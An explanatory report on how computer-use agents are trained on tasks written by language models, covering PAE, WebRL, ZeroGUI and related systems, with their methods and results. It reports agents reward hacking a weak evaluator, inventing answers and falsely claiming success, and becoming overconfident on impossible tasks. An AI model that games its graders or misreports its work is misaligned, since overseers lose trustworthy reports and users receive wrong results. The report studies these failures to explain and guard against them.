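# Self-proposed tasks for agents that learn on live websites and computers

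## What it means for an agent to set its own practice tasks

A computer-use agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, operates a web browser, phone or desktop computer to carry out an instruction in ordinary language. If a person types "find a train to Leeds that arrives before nine", the agent clicks and types its way through the railway company's website. Developers improve such agents by having them practise on tasks. Since 2024, several research groups have had a language model write these tasks instead of writing them by hand, so the developers no longer know in advance everything the agent will try to do.

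### How an agent operates a computer and learns from it

At each step of an agent's work, the surrounding software passes the model a view of the current page, the model writes an action, and the software performs it and returns the result. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers the view as a screenshot, as the page's underlying code, or as the accessibility tree, a shortened version of the code that lists each link, button and text box with its label. Every element can carry a number, so the model can write "click 1582" to press "Add to Cart" without locating the button on the screen. On a phone the actions are taps and swipes, and on a desktop they are mouse movements and keystrokes. The attempt ends when the model declares it finished, usually with an answer for the user, or reaches the step limit. Researchers call the model that chooses the actions the policy, and the record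 of one attempt, with its screens, actions and result, a trajectory.

The simplest way to train a policy is imitation. Developers collect trajectories in which a person or a stronger model completed a task, and adjust the policy until it tends to produce the same actions when it sees the same screens. The policy can also supply its own examples. It attempts many tasks, and the developers discard the failures and continue training it on the successes.

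Reinforcement learning makes use of the failures too. Each attempt earns a reward, in the plainest case 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. One common method has the policy attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

With one success in four attempts, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, no attempt differs from the average and the policy learns nothing, so a useful practice task is one that the policy completes some of the time.

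In *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small agent first imitated 412 successful trajectories recorded from a much larger model, which raised its average success rate on three live-website tests from 39.3% to 52.0%. It then practised by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks and reached 68.4%, a larger gain than imitation had given. The practice required tasks and a way to mark them, but no further demonstrations.

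### Why tasks run short

Writing good tasks by hand is slow. For WebArena, annotators explored each website and wrote 241 task templates, then filled in the blanks in each about three times to make 812 tasks. Every task also needed its own check for success. *WebVoyager* (2024), a test with 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, shows that such tasks also go stale as the sites change. When Zhou, Yang and colleagues used it that same year in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, changes to two of the websites had already made the tasks there impossible, which left 557. For XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long desktop tasks, annotators studied tutorials and software documentation before drafting anything, and a second annotator checked every draft.

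Developers cannot just train on these sets, because the same tasks measure the result. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts at OSWorld, an older desktop test, and wrote a script that replayed them without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1%, against 70.6% for the model. On a test that varied the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. A policy that has practised on the test tasks could likewise score well from memory. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues removed every task that overlapped with their tests when they cut a pool of 292,000 task instances down to their 2,200. They also removed near-duplicates and tasks on unstable websites.

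### Proposer, policy, evaluator

A language model can write thousands of tasks. The usual setup has a task proposer that writes the tasks, a policy that attempts them, and an evaluator that grades the attempts.

The proposer is a language model prompted to suggest tasks a visitor might want done on the website. It gets some information about the site, in the simplest case only the name. For example, it might write, "Find a vegetarian lasagne that takes under an hour and has at least four stars, and give its cooking time."

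The policy receives that sentence and a screenshot of the home page. It types "vegetarian lasagne" into the search box, opens the second result, scrolls down to the details and answers "50 minutes".

The evaluator, usually another prompted model, receives the task, the last few screenshots and the answer. The screenshots show a recipe that takes 50 minutes, has 4.6 stars and lists no meat, so the evaluator returns a 1. It would have returned a 0 if the policy had chosen a recipe that takes 80 minutes. No human reads the task, watches the attempt or checks the answer before the training procedure uses the score to adjust the policy and the proposer supplies the next task.

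Self-proposed practice can work because proposing a task, doing it and judging the result differ in difficulty. Zhou, Yang and colleagues argue that models are good at thinking up common tasks and at recognising from a screenshot that a task is done, but worse at doing the task. A model can then usefully set and mark tasks that it could not do itself.

An agent that is said to set its own tasks does not always write them itself. In PAE, a separate model proposes the tasks and stays unchanged while the agent trains. Other systems tie the tasks more closely to the learner. WebRL writes new tasks from the ones the policy failed, and OS-Genesis has an agent act first and then writes a task to fit what it did. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, describe self-improvement without human intervention as an aspiration and not yet the norm. People still choose the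 websites and models and write the proposer's prompt.

### A stand-in for what users will ask

In PAE's formal description of the problem, *C* is the distribution of tasks that real users will bring to the finished agent, and *R* is the true measure of whether the agent did what they wanted. Both are unknown during training, so PAE replaces them with *Ĉ*, the tasks that the proposer writes, and *R̂*, the scores that the evaluator gives. Training raises the average of *R̂* over *Ĉ*, but nothing in the procedure guarantees a high average of *R* over *C*, which is what the designer wants.

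Both substitutes can fail. *OSWorld 2.0* tried model-written task proposals, but they included unrealistic input files, shallow workflows that strung unrelated operations together, and designs that overlooked alternative solutions and so left loopholes in the scoring. It kept the method only as a source of ideas. *OSWorld 2.0* needed tasks based on professional work that takes a person an hour or more, which is much harder to invent than a recipe search, so these failures are weaker evidence against using model-written proposals for short web tasks.

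Yang and colleagues replaced a stronger evaluator with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose during training, but success on the separate test was substantially lower. The policy had learned to satisfy the evaluator instead of finishing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. The problem did not appear when they used a model of the same size trained specifically to evaluate.

A poor match between *Ĉ* and *C* can affect an agent's behavior as well as its skill. If the proposer writes a thousand search tasks and no cancellation tasks, the policy will have had no practice with cancellations before its first real one. If some tasks are ones no reasonable user should want done, training rewards the policy for doing them.

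### Where the practice happens

On a live site, the agent uses the real website while other people are using it too. WebVoyager's tasks run on live sites. PAE's main experiments and OpenWebRL also trained agents on them, and OpenWebRL collected about 54,000 trajectories during training. Live sites offer the variety that users will encounter, but they also change without notice and block automated visitors. Researchers cannot reset them either, so a review that the agent posts stays up until someone removes it.

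A self-hosted copy is a replica of a website that researchers run on their own machines. WebArena consists of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system, all filled with data from real websites, plus tools such as a map. A script returns everything to its starting state, so a mistaken purchase does no harm. The range of sites is narrow because somebody has to build each one. WebRL trained its agent on copies of this kind. Researchers often test on WebArena-Lite, which *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as a quality-controlled subset of 165 WebArena tasks, made because many of the original tasks were impossible.

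For phones and desktops, the equivalent is an emulator or virtual machine, a simulated device running inside another computer. *AndroidWorld* (2024) sets 116 tasks across 20 real Android apps on an emulated phone and checks success by inspecting the phone's stored data. It also fills in the details of each task at random, which yields millions of variants, according to *SE-GA* (2026). Resetting an emulator restores the device but does not recall a message that an app has already sent over the internet.

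### How capable the agents are in late 2026

The best agents now succeed at short tasks most of the time. When WebArena appeared in 2023, the best agent completed 14.41% of its tasks and people completed 78.24%. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena Human*, a running table of results, lists an agent from May 2026 at 80.4%. Scores on WebVoyager started at 59.1%, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) puts several current agents at about 85–90% on the tasks that are still possible. On desktop tasks, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) showed a top score of 90.2% in August.

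Agents' scores on phone tasks depend heavily on the test conditions. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reran an agent with a published AndroidWorld score of 97.4% and got 71.55%; the best agent in the same set of reruns reached 81.9%. Step limits may explain part of such gaps. According to *Coati* (2026), the official rules allow about ten steps for a simple task, while some agents that report around 90% plan for up to 120. Real devices are harder still. The agent in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld and 42.0% on a different set of tasks run on physical phones.

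Long tasks stayed difficult for longer, but scores on them are rising fast. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a partial-credit score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, and by November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported 89.3% on the corresponding part of version 2.1. These scores are not directly comparable, because the versions differ and partial credit raises the score of an agent that misses the last step. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer test with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, the best agents reach 62.3%.

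Higher success rates also make careless task-writing more dangerous. An agent that completes eight or nine tasks in ten, rather than one in seven, will carry out most of the badly chosen ones on whatever system it is using for practice.

### What the designer still decides

Gao and colleagues define a task as an environment paired with a goal. A designer who uses a task proposer still chooses the environment but leaves the goal to a model. On the recipe website, the prompt that produced the lasagne search could also have produced "leave a one-star review of the most popular lasagne", and the evaluator would return a 1 for that too if the review was posted.

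Designers can guard against this in three ways. They can restrict what the proposer may write, for instance to read-only tasks, which ask for information and don't change the website. They can filter the proposals before practice starts, removing tasks that the website cannot support or that would do harm. And they can limit what the policy may do during an attempt, by blocking purchases or by moving the practice to a private copy of the website. Each of these can fail. A restriction in a prompt works only as far as the proposer follows it, a filter has to detect harm from a sentence or two, and a block helps only if somebody foresaw the action.

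One person can read a hand-written set of 812 tasks in a day or so and know every goal the agent has practised. Nobody is going to read 292,000 generated tasks, so the designer's control over what the agent learns to pursue is only as good as the restrictions, filters and blocks used instead.

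## Proposing tasks from what a model knows about a site

A task proposer can work from just a website's name. Language models are trained on so much text about Amazon, GitHub or Allrecipes that they can list what people do there without opening a page. PAE, a 2024 system by Zhou and colleagues, uses these guesses as its practice tasks, and its experiments show fairly clearly how much an agent can learn from them.

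### How PAE works

Zhou and colleagues describe web browsing as a contextual Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model of acting step by step, and "contextual" means that the task can change from one attempt to the next. They write it as

*M* = {*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *H*, *C*}

*S* is the set of states, here screenshots with numbered elements. *A* is the set of actions: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google, or give an answer. *T* is the dynamics, which determine the page that follows an action and are supplied by the browser and the website. *H* is the horizon, or maximum number of steps, which is 10. *R* and *C* are again the true measure of success and the tasks of real users, and *R̂* and *Ĉ* replace them during training.

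The context *z* is the information about the site in the proposer's prompt, and *Ĉ*(*z*) is the distribution of tasks that the proposer writes from it. The policy *π*(*a* | *s*, *c*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it sees screen *s* and has task *c*.

Training then goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes the whole pool of tasks, 25 per request. In the main experiments this is Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024. It wrote 100,000 tasks for 13 live sites from the WebVoyager test and 30,000 for three self-hosted WebArena sites.
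2. The software draws a task *c* from the pool and opens the site at its starting page.
3. The policy writes a short thought and then an action, and repeats this until it answers or has taken 10 steps.
4. The evaluator, also Claude 3 Sonnet, receives the task, the last three screenshots and the answer. It returns 1 or 0.
5. After 4,096 attempts (2,048 on WebArena), the training procedure adjusts the policy to imitate the successful ones. Then the loop returns to step 2.

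It never returns to step 1, and the evaluator stays frozen along with the proposer.

The update in step 5 goes by the name of filtered behavior cloning. The training procedure minimises

loss = − Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *c*)

where the sum runs over every step of every attempt that the evaluator marked 1. A lower loss means that the policy has become more likely to repeat what it did in those attempts, including the thoughts it wrote before each action. Zhou and colleagues chose this method because it is simple enough to run with thousands of browsers at once. In principle any reinforcement learning algorithm would fit in its place.

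The loop needs some successes for the policy to imitate, and at first there were none. The policy was LLaVa-1.6, an open model that reads images and text, in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The smaller one scored 0% on WebVoyager. Zhou and colleagues therefore first trained both versions to imitate 11,220 trajectories that Claude 3 Sonnet had recorded on 85 other websites, including the roughly three quarters that had failed. For WebArena they added 3,000 trajectories from each of the three sites. The resulting models are the baseline for everything below.

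### What practice added

| Policy | Test | After imitation | After PAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVa-7B | WebVoyager | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| LLaVa-34B | WebVoyager | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| LLaVa-7B | WebArena Easy | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| LLaVa-7B | 85 unpractised sites | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| LLaVa-34B | 85 unpractised sites | 16.1% | 21.4% |

These figures come from Zhou and colleagues' results tables. In their text, they report a gain of 10.8 points on WebArena Easy, but the table implies 6.6.

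The scores are now out of date. The best result for an open model on WebVoyager was 33.0% in 2024, but *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reported 86.6% for a model with 9 billion parameters. The difference between the two columns still matters, because it was achieved without anyone writing training tasks or marking attempts.

Some of that difference on WebVoyager may come from the grading, because Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the practice tasks and graded both the practice and the test. A policy that had learned to get high grades from Claude would look better than it was. Human annotators checked 200 trajectories per method and disagreed with Claude on 8.6% of them, but the errors largely cancelled out, and the average scores changed by only 1.7 points. WebArena Easy avoids grading by Claude because programs check the outcome, but its tasks are easier than WebArena's. The policy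 could do almost none of the original shop and forum tasks, so Zhou and colleagues rewrote 50 simple ones for each site and kept the 108 original map tasks.

Zhou and colleagues call the 85 further sites unseen. The policy did not practise on them, but the Claude trajectories it first learned to imitate came from these same sites. The baseline had the same exposure, so the gain from 9.1% to 16.3% shows that practice on one set of sites helps on another, but it doesn't show what would happen on a site entirely new to the policy.

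An analysis of failures suggests what the agents learned. At first, the 7-billion-parameter policy often made up results, for example by reporting a trade-in price for an iPhone without reaching the page with the prices. These inventions fell from 37% to 23%. The larger policy mostly had the right plan but clicked the wrong things, and this kind of error fell from 45% to 21%. A version of the policy that acted without written thoughts still improved on the proposer's tasks, but did much worse on tasks written by people. So practice can raise *R̂* on *Ĉ* much more than it raises *R* on *C*.

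### Do models judge better than they act?

PAE assumes that a model can propose and judge tasks that it cannot do itself. Another possible explanation for PAE's results is that Claude 3 Sonnet was a better agent than LLaVa, and that the weaker model picked up its abilities through the tasks and scores.

To find out, Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude as both proposer and evaluator with Qwen2VL-7B, a small open model. The policy's success rate on WebArena Easy still rose from 18.0% to 23.1%, compared with 24.6% when it trained with Claude, even though Qwen2VL-7B completed only 7.5% of the tasks as an agent. On WebVoyager, the policy rose from 14.9% to 21.7%, while Qwen2VL-7B scored 1.4%. Since Qwen2VL-7B was a weaker agent than the policy on both benchmarks, the policy is very unlikely to have gained these points by copying a better agent.

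This is good evidence, with a few limits. The policy had already imitated thousands of Claude's trajectories, so a strong agent was still involved, at an earlier stage. The experiment also replaced the proposer and the evaluator together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. And Qwen2VL-7B's score as an agent may be a poor measure of what it understands, since the small open models mostly failed at the mechanics of operating a page. Zhou and colleagues also write that they found open models too unreliable as evaluators and had to rely on proprietary ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own Qwen results.

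Even a mediocre evaluator can be good enough for filtering the attempts that a policy imitates. Suppose the policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the evaluator passes 70% of the successes and 20% of the failures. It then passes 14 successes and 16 failures, so nearly half of the attempts that the policy imitates are successes, compared with a fifth before filtering. Filtering raises the share of successes whenever the evaluator passes a larger share of successes than of failures. However, the policy in this example also picks up habits from the 16 failures that passed.

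Real evaluators can be about that bad. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, a system that carries the same idea over to desktops and phones, checked their evaluator against human labels. They measured precision, the share of passed attempts that had really succeeded, and recall, the share of real successes that the evaluator passed:

| What the evaluator received | Precision | Recall | Agent's test score after training |
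|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's own statements | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four readings that must agree | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent's test score tracked the evaluator's precision, not its recall, because a false pass teaches the agent something wrong, while a missed success only loses one good example. Hiding the agent's statements from the evaluator helped because the agent sometimes reported success when it had failed, and the evaluator accepted the report. PAE's evaluator has to read the agent's answer because many of the tasks are questions, so it can make the same mistake.

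The gap between judging and acting also depends on the task. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) splits the gap into how much easier a kind of task is to check than to do and how much better a particular model is at checking than at doing. According to the survey, researchers have inferred this gap for agents that work from screens but have not established it. A recipe search, for example, is easy to check because the recipe is on the last screen. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which covers desktop software such as the 3D program Blender, a language-model judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, while hand-written checking programs agreed on 113. Much of the evidence was in files or in terminal output that had scrolled out of view. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds that a failure may show up in a single screenshot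 midway through a long attempt, so an evaluator that receives only the last three screenshots would miss it.

PAE's own experiments support this. When Zhou and colleagues had Claude judge every step instead of the outcome, it was too generous, and the policy ended up worse than before practice. When they had Claude write a checking program for each task, it made up web addresses for the agent to reach, which made most tasks impossible to pass. So the asymmetry holds for a fairly narrow kind of judgement: whether the last few screens and the answer match the request.

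### How much the proposer needs to see

If the proposer has only the name of a site, it will sometimes propose tasks that cannot be done there. For OpenStreetMap, Claude proposed finding the cinema closest to an address in Chicago and reporting its current showtimes, which OpenStreetMap does not have.

Zhou and colleagues gave the proposer more context. They did ten representative tasks on each WebArena site themselves, kept ten distinctive screenshots, and attached some of them to the prompt. They call these "user demos", though no users took part. The policy that practised on the resulting tasks scored 25.7% on WebArena Easy, against 24.6% with names alone, a difference of about two of the 208 tasks. On the map tasks it scored 21.7% against 19.5%, which Zhou and colleagues call a significant improvement, but this is also a difference of about two tasks, and both differences could be due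 to chance.

The effect on practice itself was larger. On the map site, the policy succeeded much less often at tasks written from the site's name alone, because many were too hard or impossible. On the shop and the forum, where a task might be to browse the patio and garden category, the name was nearly enough to write workable tasks. Impossible tasks usually do little harm in filtered imitation, since they produce no examples and waste only the attempts. They do harm when the evaluator passes an attempt anyway, for example by giving a 1 to an agent that invented showtimes, because the agent is then trained on made-up answers.

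The proposer also had slightly more to work from than "names alone". Every prompt contained an example task, and the prompt for the map site had three hand-written examples to set the difficulty.

Later work gave the proposing model more information about the site. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) started from the addresses of specific pages, such as a cinema's page for a particular film, and had a model summarise what visitors would want there before it wrote and ranked candidate tasks. Without criteria for selecting among the candidates, up to 29% were impossible to do or to check. Some required the agent to make a phone call, and others to book a flight without naming a destination. Only about 28% of the tasks in the final training set came from this method, while about two thirds came from an agent that explored randomly chosen sites and revised its task as it went, which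 produced simpler tasks.

*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) aimed for breadth, with one task on each of 203,238 websites. Its proposer reads the live page, writes three candidate tasks, checks them against the page and keeps one. Another model then carried out the tasks. Although the proposer could see the page, only about 30% of the recorded steps were left after the researchers removed broken runs and those that a judge rejected. Training a small model to imitate some of the remaining steps raised its score on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, from 25.66% to 33.33%. The small model learned from another agent's attempts, so the gain is evidence that the tasks are useful, but not that practice in PAE's sense works.

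Reading the proposed tasks isn't enough to tell which are feasible, and trying them by hand is slow. For *InSTA* (2025), which also proposes tasks from a site's name, researchers spent eight hours trying 400 proposed tasks by hand to see which were possible. At that rate, checking PAE's 100,000 tasks would take 2,000 hours.

### ZeroGUI: proposing from a screen, and learning to refuse

PAE's proposer works from a site's name, but a desktop has no name that would reveal which files are open. In ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a screenshot of a randomly chosen starting state and a list of example tasks to follow in type and content. For OSWorld, the desktop test, GPT-4o wrote ten tasks per request and more than 4,000 in all, and the agent trained on 725 of them. The trained agent scored 27.2% on the part of OSWorld that covers everyday applications. It scored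 22.3% when GPT-4o wrote tasks without the examples, and 24.1% when GPT-4o wrote one task per request instead of ten.

They also replaced filtered imitation with reinforcement learning that compares 64 attempts at the same task, so the agent learns from failed attempts too. Filtered imitation reached 24.5% on the same part of the test. PAE's agent may therefore have learned less from its tasks than it could have.

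In its headline result, ZeroGUI raised the score of UI-TARS-7B, an open agent, from 17.7% to 20.2% on all of OSWorld, but part of the training was practice on the test tasks themselves, using the evaluator's scores instead of the official ones. Practice on generated tasks alone gave 18.2%, which is within the variation between runs. On just the tasks that are possible, though, practice on generated tasks raised the score from 11.3% to 14.7%.

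OSWorld includes 30 tasks that are impossible by design, where the right response is to report failure. Based on the published averages, the agent handled about 90% of these correctly before training and about 58% after practising on generated tasks. It had become more capable but also less likely to report failure. Yang and colleagues suggest that false passes from the evaluator made it overconfident. They had anticipated the problem and asked GPT-4o for some impossible tasks. In the experiment on everyday applications, the score on impossible tasks was 41.3% with those tasks and 22.1% without them. PAE's proposer aimed only for tasks that a person could always complete, so PAE's policy had no comparable practice in reporting failure.

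### SkillWeaver: keeping the skill outside the model

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) turns practice into reusable programs instead of updating the model's weights. Its agent, which runs on GPT-4o, looks at the current page and a list of the skills it already has, then proposes several new ones to learn. It rates each by how useful it is and how many clicks it would save, and picks the one with the highest total. When an attempt succeeds, the model rewrites it as a short Python program that the agent can call later. One such program fills in the imprint, color and shape of a pill on Drugs.com and runs the search.

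After 160 rounds on each site, the agent's average success on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. On 57 tasks from four live sites, it rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, though one of the four, a car site, showed no gain. The programs also work for other agents. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, went from 9.2% to 14.1% on WebArena when it used the programs GPT-4o had written. Because the prompt lists existing skills, the proposals build on each other, and later programs call earlier ones.

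A library of named programs makes it much easier to see what an agent has practised than altered weights do. But Zheng and colleagues steered the proposer towards skills that create or modify data, because these tend to be more useful. On live sites they added instructions against creating accounts or contacting people, and during the live tests they checked every action by hand before it ran.

### What a fixed pool leaves out

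PAE instructed its proposer to imagine the most likely user of each site. At 25 tasks per request, 100,000 tasks take about 4,000 requests, all with nearly the same wording, and the model's idea of a typical visitor shapes the tasks from every request. Someone who wants to return a broken kettle or find out why a parcel went to the wrong address is a real user too, but probably not the most likely one, and more requests of the same kind will add few tasks for such users. The training scores would not reveal this gap, because the policy is scored only on tasks in the pool.

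In Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues address this by deliberately varying the user. The proposer receives a stored summary of the site and picks a persona, such as a student or a busy professional, and an intention from fixed lists. The software varies the difficulty and phrasing, and a tracker counts how often each value has come up. Vague requests stay in if they seem realistic, because real users are often vague. The designers therefore know what mixture they are training on, although the lists still reflect their own idea of who uses the web. It is unclear how much the personas contribute to Fara-1.5's 86.6% on WebVoyager, because its trajectories came from a much stronger agent than PAE had.

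The tasks in a fixed pool also don't get harder as the policy improves. Under filtered imitation, a task the policy completes nine times in ten supplies nine times as many examples as one it completes once in ten. The policy therefore trains mostly on tasks it already does well, and this gets worse as it improves. ZeroGUI skips tasks the policy always completes or always fails, but it does not write new ones to replace them.

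The remedy is to let the proposer know how the policy is doing. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the prompt for new tasks includes a summary of which earlier ones the learner found difficult. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, go further and train the proposer as well. It explores the environment, carries out its own task to prove that it is possible, and then earns a reward that depends on *p*, the share of the policy's attempts that succeed:

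difficulty reward = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

A task scores 1 if the policy completes it half the time, 0.2 if nine times in ten, and 0 if always or never. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent that practised this way completed 59.67% of the test tasks, close to the 62.65% of an agent trained on tasks written by people. The best rival method with a frozen proposer reached about 52%. Explorer-Zero also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the trained proposer alone. Liu and colleagues tested it only in simulated environments, where the software can return to the same starting state for every attempt and compare the agent's final state with the proposer's.

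## Proposing tasks from the agent's failures

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed pool of training tasks with tasks based on the agent's failures. After each round of practice, a language model writes new tasks similar to the ones the agent failed, and the agent practises on those next. The paper tested this method on five of the self-hosted WebArena sites.

### How WebRL works

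The policy starts with imitation. WebArena-Lite has 1,186 training examples besides its 165 test tasks, each with a demonstration and a program that checks the result. Qi and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the demonstrations and then had it attempt the same tasks by itself. The tasks it failed became the first seeds. Each phase of practice then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives some of the failed tasks as examples and writes new ones for the same website.
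2. A critic scores each new task. The critic is a second copy of the policy with an extra output, which predicts the chance of success from the starting page. Only tasks that score between 0.05 and 0.75 go on.
3. A language model with its own prompt removes tasks that the website cannot support.
4. Once 500 tasks have survived, the policy attempts them.
5. A reward model, WebRL's name for the evaluator, marks each attempt 1 or 0.
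6. The training procedure updates the policy and the critic on these attempts and on some past successes.
7. The newly failed tasks join the seeds.

Eight phases make 4,000 generated tasks.

The critic learns from the results of earlier attempts. If *V* is its prediction and *r* is the mark, training minimises

loss = − [ *r* log *V* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *V*) ]

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the attempt succeeds and 2.3 if it fails, so the critic's expected loss is lowest when it predicts the true success rate. Keeping only tasks with scores between 0.05 and 0.75 therefore removes those that the policy would almost always fail or usually complete, which teach it little. In the algorithm as Qi and colleagues published it, the critic's extra output starts with random values and is first trained at the end of phase 1, so its scores for the first 500 tasks can't be very informative.

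The prompt instructs GPT-4o to write tasks that are in the same domain as the examples and similarly difficult, but more diverse, and to reuse the names of places, users and products instead of inventing new ones. It doesn't instruct GPT-4o to make the tasks harder, but they still get harder because the examples are tasks that an improved policy still failed, and because the updated critic gives higher scores to what the policy has since mastered.

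### One failed task through a phase

One sample task in WebRL is to list the cancelled orders for a customer named Jennifer White, starting with the largest total. Suppose the policy forgets to clear an old filter, gets an empty list and fails. GPT-4o might then write the following variants. The variants and the scores are illustrative.

| New task | Critic's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List all cancelled orders | 0.88 | Removed as too easy |
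| List Jennifer White's pending orders, newest first | 0.41 | Kept |
| Email Jennifer White a list of her cancelled orders | 0.22 | Removed, because the site cannot send it |
| Cancel Jennifer White's largest pending order | 0.35 | Kept |
| Rank all customers by the value of their cancelled orders in each year | 0.02 | Removed as too hard |

The policy now attempts the two remaining tasks. It lists the pending orders correctly, and the training procedure stores this attempt for later use. When it tries to cancel the largest order, it opens the wrong one, so the reward model returns a 0 and the cancellation task becomes a seed. In the next phase, GPT-4o might write "cancel all of Jennifer White's pending orders". The original task was only to find information, but two phases later the agent could be practising a range of cancellation tasks.

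Qi and colleagues' examples include a more helpful kind of variant. The policy failed a vaguely worded task in phase 1, and a task in phase 2 made the same request more clearly by asking for the results by year. The policy completed this task, and Qi and colleagues argue that doing so also helped it with the vague one.

### Keeping what earlier phases taught

A policy that trains on a new set of tasks in every phase can lose skills it learned in earlier ones. WebRL limits this in two ways, and the first is the loss it uses to update the policy:

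loss = average of ( *β* log [ *π*(*a* | *s*, *c*) ÷ *π*<sub>old</sub>(*a* | *s*, *c*) ] − *A*(*s*, *a*, *c*) )²

Here *π* is the policy in training and *π*<sub>old</sub> is the policy at the end of the previous phase. *A* is the advantage, a measure of how much better the action was than expected. The logarithm is zero if the probability of an action has not changed, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen. The loss is therefore smallest when

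new probability = old probability × *e*<sup>*A*/*β*</sup>

The loss is lowest when a good action has become more likely, or a bad one less likely, by a certain factor, and it rises again if the change goes further. The number *β* sets how close the policy must stay to its previous version. PAE's filtered imitation does not limit how much the policy can change.

WebRL calculates the advantage from the critic's predictions. For any step before the last,

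*A* = ½ (*V*<sub>next</sub> − *V*<sub>now</sub>) + ½ (*r* − *V*<sub>now</sub>)

Suppose the critic predicts a 40% chance of success before a click and 60% after it. If the attempt succeeds, the click's advantage is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the attempt fails because of a later mistake, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so a helpful click in a failed attempt is penalized only slightly. With *β* = 1, the target is to make the click about 1.5 times as likely after the success and 0.9 times as likely after the failure. With *β* = 0.1, the target after the success would be to make it about 55 times as likely. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the policy got worse at *β* = 0.01, which puts almost no restraint on how much the policy changes.

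The second safeguard is the replay buffer, a store of past successes that the training procedure mixes in with the new attempts. It starts with the demonstrations, and each phase adds its successes. The buffer excludes old failures because their helpful steps would keep getting small penalties like the −0.1 above. When Qi and colleagues included old failures, progress was slower and less steady. Without replay, performance declined over the phases.

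The procedure replays only those actions from stored successes whose perplexity falls within a set range. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability that the policy gives to each token in an action, and the range corresponds to probabilities between 50% and 95%. In a test on the first phase, replaying these actions gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% for replaying everything, 27.9% for replaying only the most familiar actions, and 23.0% for replaying only the least familiar. The lead over replaying everything is just four of 165 tasks, so the evidence that unfamiliar actions do harm is stronger than the evidence that the filter as a whole helps.

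### What the practice achieved

| Policy | Before training | After imitation | After WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

These are success rates on WebArena-Lite's 165 test tasks. Qi and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 47.3% for the largest model, a difference of three tasks. The gains were uneven across sites. The smaller Llama model went from 6.7% to 46.7% on the code-hosting site but gained only one task out of 30 on the map site.

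The results were strong for open models in 2024, but leading agents now do far better. By May 2025, Wei, Yao and colleagues had presented a simpler form of reinforcement learning for web agents in *WebAgent-R1*, though they too found the initial imitation important.

GPT-4o, which proposed the tasks, completed only 13.9% of the test tasks when given a simple prompt, fewer than the policy completed before it began practicing. As in PAE's experiment with Qwen2VL-7B, the proposer did not have to be a better agent than the learner.

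New tasks account for at most about 12 of the 22 points that the policy gained after imitation, and the rest comes from the training method. DigiRL, an earlier method that practises on a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3% with the same Llama model, and WebRL ended only slightly above that when Qi and colleagues ran it without new tasks. The comparison doesn't show that the tasks have to come from failures, though, and 4,000 new tasks of any sort might have done as well.

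The wording of the proposer's prompt made little difference. Three versions led to final scores of 42.4%, 40.6% and 43.6%, and the highest and lowest differ by only five tasks. This is weak evidence about prompts in general, because all three gave GPT-4o much the same instructions about domain, difficulty and names. None restricted the kinds of action a task could require.

The reward model agreed with the checking programs on 80.8% of attempts at the test tasks, and with human labels on 79.4% of 100 other attempts. Prompted versions of GPT-4 scored between 70% and 74%. At 80% accuracy, about 100 of the 500 judgments in each phase are wrong. A failed attempt wrongly judged a success goes into the replay buffer, where later phases can train on it again. A success wrongly judged a failure adds a seed for something the policy can already do, which matters less because the critic should remove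 variants that are too easy.

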